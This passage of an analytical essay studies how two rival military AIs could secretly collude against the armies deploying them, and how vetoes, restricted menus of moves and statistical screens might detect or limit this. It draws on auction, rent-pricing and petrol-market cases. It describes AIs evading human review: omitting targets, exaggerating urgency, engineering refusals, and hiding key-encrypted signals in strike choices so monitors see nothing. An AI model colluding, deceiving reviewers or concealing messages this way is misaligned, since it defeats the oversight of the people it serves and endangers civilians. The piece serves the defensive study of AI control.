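Real reviewers refuse proposals that look bad rather than rejecting at random. Eight equally useful bridges all look good, so the AI may keep its full 3 bits. Even if officers always refuse the same two bridges, perhaps because those are near a hospital, the AI can choose among the other six and send about 2.6 bits every time. That is more than it could send if officers rejected a quarter of proposals at random.

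An AI could learn its reviewers' habits. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) cites evidence that people accept or reject algorithmic advice in predictable ways, depending largely on how confident they are in their own decisions. The paper uses these patterns to improve the performance of human-AI teams, but an AI with other aims could use them to avoid refusals. It could also deliberately propose something that officers are sure to reject, so that a night without a strike becomes a ninth signal.

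A veto works better against deliberate mistakes. An AI can send several bits by proposing one poor strike in a hundred, but not if an officer recognises the strike as poor and stops it. Competent reviewers can therefore limit the AI to signals that do North little harm.

### Strikes that nobody proposes

In the power-line cartel, each AI betrays its side by leaving the enemy's power lines off its list of proposed targets. Suppose 20 targets are worth hitting tonight and North can strike ten. North's AI submits ten good targets, none of them power lines. If the officers reject two, the army makes eight strikes, and if they reject all ten, it makes none, but the power lines survive in both cases.

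A veto also causes fewer quarrels between the AIs than a device that sometimes orders a strike neither of them wanted. If only North's AI can propose strikes, any strike on South's power lines means that it broke the bargain. Vetoes do weaken the cartel's punishments, since officers will refuse some of the retaliatory strikes too. Suppose officers on both sides refuse a share *v* of strikes on power lines. With the points used earlier, a successful deviation still gains 2, but each later day of open conflict costs only (1 − *v*)(2 − *v*). If *p* is the chance that the war lasts another day, the bargain can hold when

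*p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ 2 / [(1 − *v*)(2 − *v*)].

The left side is the expected number of later days. It has to be at least 1 without vetoes, and at least 2.7 if officers refuse half of all such strikes. In a war that lasts for months, this increase makes little difference.

People may also be less alert to omissions. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) distinguish errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. They cite research finding that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. An officer can expect an inquiry for approving a strike on a school, but probably not for failing to think of the power lines.

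The AI could even make the officers responsible for the omission. It might propose hitting the power lines at an hour when the blast would kill a civilian repair crew, knowing that the officers would refuse. The record would then show that the AI suggested the target and the officers rejected it.

An omission becomes harder to hide as other targets run out. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites an Axios report that by July the American commander had told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. In the same situation, North's officers could look at what was still standing and ask why, but they would need a list of targets that their own AI had not compiled.

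### Asking for more than a yes or no

Officers can also order strikes that the AI never suggested, as headquarters did with raids in the trenches. Suppose they order one a day and choose the target at random, which they can do without suspecting anything about power lines. If they pick from 100 individual targets, the chance that they hit the power lines at least once in six weeks is 1 − 0.99⁴², or 34%. If they first pick one of 20 kinds of target, including power lines, the chance rises to 88%.

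These strikes also make monitoring harder for the cartel, because South's AI cannot tell who ordered them. But some of North's strikes then rest on human judgement alone, which may be worse than the AI's. If officers choose one strike in ten, North keeps most of the AI's benefit.

The human could also ask the AI for several options. Military systems can already do this. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the Maven Smart System, the American targeting software, weighed the available weapons and gave a commander options for dealing with a threat.

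If North's AI offers three of its eight near-equal targets and the officer's choice is unpredictable, the AI can send at most 1.4 bits, the same as if a device drew one of the three at random. But people choose less randomly than a device does. If the officer takes the first option 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the AI can send up to 2.1 bits. Shuffling the options before the officer sees them would help if the officer tends to favour the top of the page.

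An AI can leave out the power lines as easily when it offers three options as when it offers one. Officers learn more if they name the target and ask the AI what a strike on it would achieve. The AI may lie, but its answer gives officers a claim to check against engineers' views, other AI systems' answers or captured documents, which an omission does not.

### What landlords did with their veto

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in 2024, alleging that competing landlords shared private data through the software and used it to align their rents. The Federal Register (2025) reprints the amended complaint, which describes in detail how people used their power to refuse the recommendations.

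Every morning, a property manager could accept the recommended rent for each type of flat, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. The manager could accept all the recommendations at once but had to reject them one at a time, giving a specific business reason for each. A RealPage adviser read the reasons and referred disagreements to the manager's superior. RealPage replied that landlords were free to reject its recommendations, according to PBS's *Justice Department accuses real estate software company RealPage of scheme*.

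The software also had an "auto-accept" feature that could approve its own recommendations. By default, it approved changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week. According to the complaint, RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant landlords to turn the feature on with the limits set to 0%. The feature would approve nothing at first, but the advisers would then only have to persuade the landlords to raise the limits.

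Landlords could reject RealPage's recommended rents, but most refusals were small adjustments. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1% of it. By that measure, landlords accepted 40% to 50% of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. Nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%. If two possible recommendations differed by 12%, a rival who saw only the final rent could usually tell which one the software had made.

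Rejecting every recommendation would not have removed the software's influence either. After a manager set the rent for a type of flat, the software used competitors' private data to adjust the price for each flat and lease length. North would have the same problem if officers chose the target but left the timing and the weapon to the AI.

These are allegations, and RealPage settled without admitting them. The landlords also stood to gain from higher rents, so they had little reason to resist, whereas North's officers have strong reasons to resist a cartel. The case is still useful evidence of how the effort of refusing can affect the way people use a veto.

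The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) would bar RealPage from offering an auto-accept feature unless each user sets the limits. RealPage also could not impede or discourage users from rejecting a recommendation, or reward them for accepting one. Landlords could still record why they rejected recommendations. North could similarly make refusing a move as quick as approving it, and never require officers to justify a refusal to the AI's supplier.

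### Managers who overrule software

Many companies let people veto the prices their software sets. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, most of whom worked at the online retailer Zalando, write that pricing systems are typically not fully autonomous and that managers can often adjust or override the prices.

A laboratory experiment gives some grounds for optimism about this arrangement. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), people competed on price and could use an algorithm that, when playing against itself, colluded more than humans did. Some participants could hand pricing over to it completely, while others received its recommendations and could override them. Participants delegated 45% to 86% of the time, and more often when they could override the algorithm. In both groups, prices were lower than when two people competed without it. The researchers conclude that human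 control may turn a collusive algorithm into a competitive one, but the override cannot be the whole explanation, because prices were also lower in the group without it.

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, a study of real hotels, found a problem with human review. Managers find it burdensome to keep changing prices, and the hotels in the data changed theirs only about once a month. A manager might ignore advice to raise a room from €100 to €105 but act on advice to raise it to €112. The pricing software therefore does best by exaggerating, and the managers then set worse prices. The researchers estimate that hotels would earn more if the software set prices alone, even though those prices would no longer reflect what the managers know.

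*On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, a summary from the researchers' university, suggests this bias is probably common wherever people review an algorithm's advice. The hotel software exaggerated even though it was trying to raise the hotel's revenue. If officers act only on urgent proposals, North's AI has a reason to make every proposal sound urgent, whether or not it belongs to a cartel.

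### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which might be wrong, and participants could change theirs.

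Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was about 20% among people who knew least about AI, peaked at 25% among those with some knowledge, and fell to 16% among those who knew most. People who got every practice question right switched 18% of the time after advice from an AI, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. The best reviewer is therefore an officer who could do the AI's job, but few of North's officers can.

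Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the right answer, cadets followed wrong advice from an AI an estimated 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Training may explain the gap, but the cadets took the test three years after the public and had also done much better during practice.

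If North's officers matched the cadets, they would stop more than nine in ten clearly wrong proposals. But they would need the same advantages. Participants in both experiments committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer who reads the AI's proposal first has no independent answer to compare it with. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found independent checking to be among the most effective remedies for automation bias.

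They also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more such errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An AI with a long record of good proposals would face less scrutiny when it made a bad one.

Both experiments tested errors of commission, because participants always gave an answer before any advice appeared. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure errors of omission, which matter more for the power lines. The aircraft task also had a right answer, whereas a choice between two equally useful bridges does not.

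### A target every 86 seconds

American and Israeli forces used Maven, whose main contractor is Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 war against Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. According to O'Connor, the total reached 13,000 after a month. Newsmax reports that after three weeks the American campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, or one every three to five minutes.

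Officers can review targets in parallel, and planners prepare some before a war begins, so officers may have had more than 86 seconds to decide on each target. The time available per target depends on the size of the staff as well as the pace. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. If 2,000 people worked around the clock for a day on 1,000 targets, each target would get 48 hours of human attention. With 20 people, each would get 29 minutes.

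Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review the intelligence behind each target and that mistakes would follow. He also said that armies mainly use these systems to produce as many targets as possible. An officer under that pressure is unlikely to ask what the list of targets has left out.

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians were killed, 120 of them children, while Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports 123 children. The building had once belonged to a military site. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst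 recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

Maven's role is disputed. Outlook India, citing the Washington Post, reports that Pentagon investigators blamed old intelligence, old imagery and too much reliance on AI-assisted targeting. US Central Command staff had apparently expected Maven to detect stale or conflicting information. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November, according to O'Connor.

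The two accounts are compatible. Zee News reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned, and software can work as designed while its users rely on it for checks it doesn't make. Officials also said the pace had left less time for checks before approval. Nobody alleges that an AI hid anything, yet the reviewers failed to stop a strike that an independent look at public satellite images might have prevented. An AI that wanted to mislead them would have made their job harder.

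Vetoing more of an AI's proposed moves would not necessarily make an army safer. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system on the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and shot the airliner down, killing 290 people.

### Where a veto works

A veto is most useful when moves are few, slow and large, and people can judge them without the AI's help. Ten officers working eight hours each could together spend 20 hours reviewing each of four major decisions, but less than five minutes reviewing each of 1,000 strikes.

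In the pipeline negotiation, for example, North's AI made larger concessions when South's draft gave the inspections to the AIs. Ministers might never have noticed this pattern, but they could still read the clause and decide whether they wanted AIs as inspectors. If they refused, the cartel would lose what it was bargaining for, however well its members had signalled. A veto also works against other bargains that depend on a conspicuous act, such as withdrawing from a valley. It works less well against a bargain to attack weakly, because officers would have to know how strong the attack should have been.

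A slow decision doesn't help if the reviewers get all their information from the AI. In *AI 2027*, two governments had the time and power to reject a peace treaty, but they approved it because they trusted the AIs that had proposed it. Ministers who want a real veto need their own technical experts, who should write down what they would accept before they see the AI's draft.

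## Limiting the AI to a short menu of moves

North could also restrict its AI to a menu, a fixed list of moves that officers write in advance. A choice among *k* moves carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so a shorter menu lowers the limit on how much information the AI can send with each choice.

Suppose that for each night's strike, North's AI picks one of eight targets, one of 24 hours and one of four weapons. Officers could choose the hour themselves, then the weapon too, and then cut the list of targets to two.

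| What the AI chooses | Options | Limit per strike (bits) | Limit for 42 strikes (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, hour and weapon | 768 | 9.6 | 403 |
| Target and weapon | 32 | 5 | 210 |
| Target only | 8 | 3 | 126 |
| One of two targets | 2 | 1 | 42 |

North's AI had to send 22 bits to make the bargain over the three valleys. Even with a menu of only two targets, it could send that many in six weeks if South's AI saw every strike clearly.

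Unlike the draw and the veto, a menu narrows the channel without relying on the AI's honesty or the officers' judgement of each proposal. A menu of eight limits the AI to 3 bits per strike, even if it is willing to make terrible moves to send a message. But the AI can still spare South's power lines by never choosing them from the menu.

### Messages in the last three digits

The United States tried this remedy on human bidders after some had apparently used prices to send messages. Between August 1996 and January 1997, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, auctioned 1,479 mobile licences, three (called D, E and F) in each of 493 numbered local markets. The format was the same as in the German auction. Firms could bid any whole number of dollars above a minimum, and after each round the FCC published all the bids and the bidders' names.

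*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes two firms, USWest and McLeod, competing for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. The firms traded bids there in rounds 52, 55, 58 and 59. In round 59, USWest also bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the high bid of $287,000 since round 24. McLeod could tell from the last three digits that the bid was really about Rochester.

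McLeod took Waterloo back for $345,000, which was $58,000 more than its earlier bid, and then bid for Rochester once more. In round 64, USWest bid $62,378 for a licence McLeod held in Marshalltown, Iowa, and $1,059,000 for Rochester. McLeod did not bid for Rochester again.

Three free digits allow 1,000 endings, or just under 10 bits, and naming one of 493 markets takes only 8.9 bits. The digits cost USWest a few hundred dollars at most, although the company also risked having to buy a licence in Waterloo.

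Some firms retaliated without a code. NorthCoast and NextWave were competing for Canton, Ohio, when NorthCoast bid $1,339,011 for a licence in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, that NextWave had held for more than 100 rounds. (The ending 011 meant nothing, since NorthCoast used it on many bids.) NextWave took Harrisburg back for $1,473,000, and NorthCoast won Canton.

Cramton and Schwartz used a program to search all 23,157 bids for this behaviour, checked the results by hand and confirmed 37 bouts of retaliation. Firms used coded digits in 23 of them and won the contested licence in 12. They retaliated without a code in the other 14 and won in 7. They succeeded about half the time either way, so the digits may have added little to a threat that the rival already understood. The comparison is rough because the researchers discarded uncoded cases whose purpose was unclear.

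Six of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly. They won 476 licences, or about 40% of the spectrum weighted by population covered. On the D and E licences they paid $2.50 per person covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34. On the F licences, which the FCC had reserved for smaller firms and where competition was stronger, both groups paid about the same.

Sprint accounts for part of that gap. It did not signal and paid $6.16 per person, while the other non-signalling bidders averaged $3.58. After adjusting for Sprint and for differences between markets, Cramton and Schwartz still found that signallers paid about $1.36 less per person.

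Yet prices were not noticeably low on the licences that firms won by signalling. Cramton and Schwartz put the direct loss at $12 million to $18 million, in an auction that raised over $2 billion, and the punishments pushed up other prices by about $5.5 million. They think these figures understate the harm, because firms signal where competition is fiercest and prices would be high anyway, and because the threat of retaliation may keep prices down even where no firm retaliates. They also stress that their evidence is circumstantial, that the apparent signals may be coincidences, and that they make no claim about what any bidder intended.

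### Nine permitted bids

The FCC later stopped letting firms type in their bids, so they could no longer add a market number to a bid. Instead, each bidder clicked on one of nine amounts for each licence, from the minimum to as much as 80% or 90% above the standing price. The last three digits of a typed bid could carry almost 10 bits, whereas a choice among nine amounts carries at most 3.2.

*Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) compares one large auction from before the change with three from after it. It counts jump bids, which exceed the minimum by more than 5% and which bidders can use to signal or intimidate.

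| Auction | Permitted amounts per licence | Bids at the minimum | Jump bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | Any | 51% | 4.3% |
| 2000–01 | 9 | 98.9% | 1.0% |
| 2006 | 9 | 98.5% | 1.1% |
| 2008 | 1 (3 for a few licences) | 99.97% | 0.03% |

Most licences in 2008 had only one permitted amount, so the last fall was almost automatic and the 2006 figures are more informative. The 2006 menu allowed 3.2 bits to be hidden in the size of each bid, but firms chose the minimum so consistently that a bidder who wanted to look normal could have hidden only about 0.16 bits.

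The menu may not fully explain the change. The 1995–96 auction had many small bidders and no minimum opening prices, and the licences and the industry changed over the following decade. Bajari and Yeo say that their data cannot test for collusion directly. Bidders may have found subtler ways to collude after the reform, or nobody may have colluded in any of the four auctions.

### Retaliation without a code

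The menu restricted how much a firm could bid but not which licence it bid on. In the 2006 auction, T-Mobile held the high bid on a licence for Hawaii from round 55 until a smaller company, Cavalier Wireless, outbid it. In round 117, T-Mobile took Hawaii back and also bid on Columbia, Missouri, which Cavalier had held since round 62. T-Mobile never bid on Columbia at any other time. Cavalier reclaimed Columbia in the next round and did not bid on Hawaii again.

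T-Mobile could have made the same threat with any of the nine permitted amounts. There were 1,122 licences on offer, so the choice of licence could carry up to 10.1 bits, slightly more than the three digits could.

In 2006 the FCC considered hiding bidders' names. It decided to publish them if the bidders were together entitled to bid for at least three times the spectrum on sale. The ratio was 3.04, so it published them. In 2008 it hid the names, and during the auction it published only the high bid on each licence. Some smaller firms objected, because seeing who else was bidding helped them reassure their lenders about what the licences were worth.

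Using their main definition, Bajari and Yeo counted 136 bouts of apparent retaliation in the 2006 auction and 78 in the 2008 auction. Their strictest definition gave 38 and 17, and their loosest gave 317 and 275. The 2008 auction also had more than twice as many bids, so the rate under the main definition fell from 8.4 to 2.1 bouts per thousand bids.

A firm that cannot see who outbid it can only guess where to retaliate, so many of the 78 remaining bouts are probably ordinary bids that happened to fit the definition. Some of the 136 may be ordinary bids too. Bajari and Yeo do not treat the drop as conclusive evidence that hiding the names reduced collusion.

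In a war between two states, each side knows who fired, so North and South cannot hide their identities from each other. North can hide only whether its AI or an officer chose the target.

### One price a day in Perth

Restricting moves can also make coordination easier. Since January 2001, petrol stations in Perth, Western Australia, have had to submit the next day's price to the state government by 2 p.m. and keep to it for 24 hours. Stations can choose any price, and the government publishes all the prices so that drivers can compare them.

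*Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) studied every station's prices over about 15 years. Prices moved in cycles of one large rise followed by several days of small cuts. Until 2009, the rises came on various days of the week. By 2012, the big retailers had settled on a rise every Thursday and a cut of 2 cents a litre on each of the following days.

BP, the largest retailer, led the change by raising its prices on Wednesdays from April 2009, and its rivals followed on Thursdays. In August, Caltex moved its rise to Friday, and the other rivals copied it. BP kept to Wednesday for four months, although this made its stations 10% to 15% more expensive than their rivals for two days a week. The pattern then broke down for a while.

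In one week of March 2010, BP skipped its Wednesday price rise and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday instead. The following week, Caltex, Woolworths and Coles all raised theirs on Thursday. BP then went back to leading with rises at some of its stations on Wednesdays. In at least 90% of weeks, the typical price at those stations exactly matched what each of the other three companies charged the next day.

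About ten weeks later, BP appears to have tested whether the others would move on Thursday without its lead, but Coles and Woolworths did not. BP repeated the test several times, and from August 2012 the retailers kept to the pattern without a leader.

The average margin rose from 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 to 10.01 cents afterwards. Margins also rose elsewhere in Australia, so Byrne and de Roos attribute only 1.0 to 3.5 cents of the increase to Perth itself, depending on the years they compare. They cannot rule out that the retailers also talked to each other.

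The daily rule had already been in force for eight years when this began, so it does not produce coordination by itself. But a comparison with Melbourne suggests that it helped. Retailers there could change prices at any hour, and *Negotiating Coordination* found that they took five years to settle on a new pattern and that margins eventually rose by 30%. Much of the conflict was over how many hours a smaller firm could wait before following a price rise. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports Byrne's view that Perth changed faster and more smoothly because the daily rule left no hours to bargain over.

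A menu limits how much two AIs can say to each other, but it could still help them coordinate because it leaves them less to agree on. It could even help them build a code. If both AIs know the same numbered list of eight permitted targets, they no longer need to exchange the roughly 15 bits it could take to agree on an order for eight items.

North should therefore keep its menu secret and change it often. If its AI were equally likely to choose any of eight targets each time, South would see all eight after about 22 strikes on average, but would still not know how North had numbered them.

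Hiding information can also backfire. After an Australian court case over a service that shared petrol prices among retailers, one large retailer lost access to its rivals' detailed prices. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that competition then weakened. A firm that cannot see its rivals' prices cannot react to them quickly, which commits it to its own price.

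In a more recent test of a timing rule, Germany has allowed petrol stations since 1 April 2026 to raise prices only at noon, although they can cut them at any time. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026) found that average margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, with no significant effect on diesel. The study compared only the two weeks before the rule with the two weeks after it, according to taz's *Studie*. By September, prices had not fallen as supporters had hoped, according to n-tv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026). A station that cannot raise its price again until the next noon has a reason to set a high price at noon, so the higher margins are not evidence of coordination.

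### The missing eighths

In the early 1990s, dealers on the American stock exchange NASDAQ quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. A dealer offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a higher one, and earns the difference, called the spread. The smallest possible spread was therefore 12.5 cents.

Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 actively traded shares. In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in one, three, five or seven eighths. The fractions they used are 25 cents apart, so the spread was at least that wide.

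If this was collusion, the price grid made it easy. "Skip every second step" is an obvious rule that dealers could discover without talking, and they could all see on their screens when someone broke it. The rule was also profitable because the steps were large. If prices had moved in single cents, the same rule would have guaranteed a spread of only 2 cents.

Later events support this reading. Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that on 27 May dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths much more often, and average spreads fell by nearly half. The same happened with Apple on the next trading day. The shares themselves are unlikely to have changed so suddenly.

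Other economists disagreed. Kandel and Marx (1997), in *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, offered another explanation for the missing eighths by showing that when prices must move in fixed steps, competition does not necessarily push spreads down to dealers' costs. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, whose title is almost the same as the original paper's, attributes the pattern to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer even if others quote better prices. According to Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003), the publicity led to two federal investigations and, from January 1997, to new trading rules.

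The case suggests that officers should avoid menus that divide naturally into two groups. If North's menu lists four bridges and four power stations, two AIs could both think of the rule "bridges only".

### Target, timing and sequence

Even if officers fix the hour and the weapon, the AI can signal through its choice of target. Unless officers require a strike every night, it can also signal by proposing nothing, which adds another option to the menu.

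Officers could make the AI use each of the eight menu entries once every eight nights, so that it couldn't always avoid one target, such as the power lines if they are on the menu. But the AI could still choose the order. Eight targets can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so each round of eight strikes can carry up to 15.3 bits, compared with 24 bits if the AI chose freely every night. North's AI needed 13 bits to show willingness and choose a division of the valleys, so one round would be enough. Officers could remove the AI's remaining choice by drawing the order of targets at random.

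A short menu for each move can also leave an AI a great deal of freedom when it makes many moves at once. Copenhagen Economics' *Switching it up* analyses a later American spectrum auction in which bidders stated how many blocks they wanted in each local market, up to four. In round 37, demand fell in Los Angeles and a few other large markets and rose in all 90 of the smallest markets, usually by exactly four blocks. This pattern suggests that a single bidder was responsible.

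Copenhagen Economics considers it unlikely that this bidder just wanted those 90 markets. It might have been hiding its real targets until later, or it might have given up a block in a contested market as an offer to compromise and moved its bidding rights to small markets in case its rivals refused. Whatever the reason, a bidder that can ask for between zero and four blocks in each of 90 markets can send up to 209 bits in one round. An army that launches 90 strikes a day has the same problem, so its menu would have to limit the whole day's plan.

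The auction's rules did make such a move risky. A bidder could withdraw its demand from a market only if others also wanted the spectrum there, so it might have had to buy licences it did not want. In the 1996–97 auction, by contrast, a firm could make a coded bid and then withdraw it once its rival had read the message. North could similarly refuse to let its AI cancel a strike after South has seen the preparations.

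### The cost of lost discretion

Honest bidders probably lost little under the FCC's menu, since they chose the lowest permitted amount about 99% of the time. The menu also applied to every bidder. But if North adopts a menu and South does not, only North gives up good moves.

A simple model shows roughly how much a short menu lowers the value of the AI's best available move. Suppose 100 moves are available each night, with values drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and officers have to write the menu before they know that night's values. The best of *k* moves is then worth *k*/(*k* + 1) on average. An AI would average 0.99 if it could choose from all 100 moves and 0.89 if it had a menu of eight.

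| Entries on the menu | Limit per move (bits) | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 | 2% |
| 16 | 4 | 5% |
| 8 | 3 | 10% |
| 4 | 2 | 19% |
| 2 | 1 | 33% |

At first, each bit that North removes from the channel roughly doubles the loss. Officers could do better than the model by listing moves that are usually good, but on some nights only one move is good. In the chess position with a single good move, a menu without that move would leave the player at least seven pawns worse off. South could also work out what was on the menu, move its air defences to those targets and leave the rest unprotected.

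North could let its AI request an exception when the menu has no good move, but exceptions are informative because they are rare. One exception in six weeks can fall on any of 42 nights, so its date alone can carry 5.4 bits. Leaving exceptions to the officers raises the same difficulty as asking them which moves to exempt from random replacement.

### A menu for both sides

If South accepted a similar menu, North would no longer be at a disadvantage. But nobody can impose a menu on two states at war, as the FCC could on its bidders. Each side would also be tempted to break the agreement. In the model, a menu of eight leaves out the best of the 100 moves on 92% of nights.

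North could see whether South had struck a target that was not on the menu, but not whether South's AI or an officer had chosen it, so an agreement that restricted only the AIs would be almost impossible to check. The two sides could apply the menu to all strikes, whoever chose them, but that would also take away their officers' discretion.

Many German petrol stations broke the pricing rule even though an official database records every station's prices. In the first six weeks, 2,995 of 15,240 stations raised prices at forbidden times, according to DPA's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (2026). They did so about 17,000 times, or on less than 3% of the days on which a station could have broken the rule. That would be a good record for a consumer law, but a few forbidden strikes might end an agreement between enemies.

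Agreeing on a menu would also give both AIs the same list of moves, which North would otherwise keep secret. If the AIs helped draft the menu, they could write their own bargain into it. A clause protecting power lines on both sides would look humane and might well save civilian lives, so the ministers who signed it would have trouble telling whose interests it served.

North does not need South's consent to limit what its own AI can say. A cartel needs messages in both directions, so a menu on one side can disrupt it. North also loses less if it restricts only details that rarely affect the result. In the first table, fixing the hour and the weapon removes 6.6 of the 9.6 bits per strike. North loses almost nothing by this when the target is a bridge that will still be there tomorrow. But if the target is a convoy crossing the bridge at dawn, the hour matters, and the officers who set it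 would have to know when the convoy was coming.

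## Searching the record of moves for signs of collusion

North could also search the record of moves for signs of collusion after letting its AI choose freely. Statistical tests that do this are called screens. Some screens look for messages hidden in the choice of moves. Others look for the result of collusion, which is that the AIs compete less hard than they should.

### Signals that look random

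Cramton and Schwartz could search thousands of spectrum bids for coded threats because the code used public market numbers. A more careful sender would disguise its message with a key, a string of random bits that only the sender and receiver know.

Suppose North's AI strikes a northern bridge to send 0 and a southern one to send 1. It wants to send 1010 over four nights, and the key is 0110. It compares the two strings one bit at a time, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ, which gives 1100. It therefore strikes two southern bridges and then two northern ones. South's AI compares 1100 with the key in the same way and recovers 1010.

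North's analysts see only 1100. With the key 1001, the same strikes would have meant 0101, and each of the 16 possible keys gives a different message. If the key is random and the AIs use it only once, the analysts can learn nothing about the message from the strikes. The strikes also look like the choices of an honest AI that tosses a coin between equally good bridges. The mark that Kim and colleagues hid in chess moves also relies on a key.

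The disguise fails if an honest AI would not have chosen its moves by coin toss, but the sender can avoid this with a method like AgentMark's, which keeps the AI's usual probabilities. North's better hope is that two rival AIs will struggle to agree on a key.

The cartel's members gain only if they change the course of the war, and encrypting their messages doesn't hide that change. South's power lines, for example, keep standing whether or not anyone can read the messages. Screening for results can also catch a tacit bargain, which involves no signal to find. However, it requires some idea of how an honest contest would go. Economists have tried several ways to work this out for markets.

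### Prices that hardly move

Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues (2005), in *A Variance Screen for Collusion*, studied a cartel that rigged bids to supply frozen perch to the American military. When the cartel collapsed, the average price fell by 16%, from $3.54 to $2.97 a pound. The standard deviation, which measures how far weekly prices typically differed from the average, rose by 263%, from about 8 cents to 28 cents. The cost of fresh perch also became more variable, but only by 52%.

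A cartel's prices should be steady, because its members have to coordinate every change and may pass on only part of a change in costs to avoid making customers suspicious. The screen therefore divides the standard deviation of each seller's prices by their average, then looks for neighbouring sellers with high prices and unusually low ratios. In the perch market, this ratio more than quadrupled after the cartel collapsed.

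Abrantes-Metz and colleagues applied the screen to more than 260 petrol stations around Louisville, Kentucky, using prices from 1996 to 2002. They found no suspicious groups, and the highest ratio was only about one and a half times the lowest. The stations may have been competing, or the screen may have missed a cartel. In an earlier attempt to screen for collusion, a unit of the US Justice Department investigated identical bids for six years in the 1970s without uncovering a conspiracy.

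The screen works only if collusion makes prices steadier, and collusion does not always do this. Perth's petrol retailers coordinated on a price that jumped every Thursday and then fell for six days, so a search for steady prices could easily have missed them. A similar test for regular firing times would have picked out the British "evening gun" in the trenches. But two AIs could evade such a test without giving anything up by varying the hour of their harmless strikes.

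### Bids that no competitor would make

A stronger kind of screen looks for behaviour that makes no sense for a firm trying to win. In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (2022), Chassang, Kawai and colleagues examined about 7,000 city auctions and 78,000 national auctions for public works in Japan. Each firm submits a sealed bid, and the lowest bidder wins the contract at the price it bid. Surprisingly few losing bids were just above the winning one.

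That gap is suspicious because a winner with no close rival could have asked for more. Suppose a firm with cost *c* bids *b* and expects to win with probability *D*(*b*). Its expected profit is *D*(*b*) × (*b* − *c*). If the firm is competing, raising its bid by a fraction *r* must not increase this profit. Since its cost cannot be negative, it follows that

*D*((1 + *r*)*b*) ≤ *D*(*b*) / (1 + *r*).

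Raising a competitive firm's bids by 2% would therefore lose it at least 2% of its contracts, on average. An investigator can check this by adding 2% to all of a firm's past bids and recounting its wins. A competitive firm that had won 200 contracts should lose about four, and the chance of it losing none is only about one in fifty.

The same method works for lower bids. In both sets of auctions, cutting a bid by 2% would have made a firm more than four times as likely to win. A competitive firm would have made that cut unless its profit margin was less than about 3% of its bid.

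The test makes few assumptions about what firms know or how their costs vary, but it assumes that firms learn from past bids and that winning one contract does not affect the cost of the next. The second assumption might not hold for a firm whose workers are already busy. Chassang and colleagues also caution that failing the test does not prove collusion.

Still, the pattern appeared where one would expect a cartel. It was stronger in auctions with high bids. Japan's competition authority had accused four groups of firms in the national data of rigging bids, and in three of them the gap disappeared after the investigation began. The exception was a group of concrete suppliers that at first denied the charges and seems to have kept colluding for some time.

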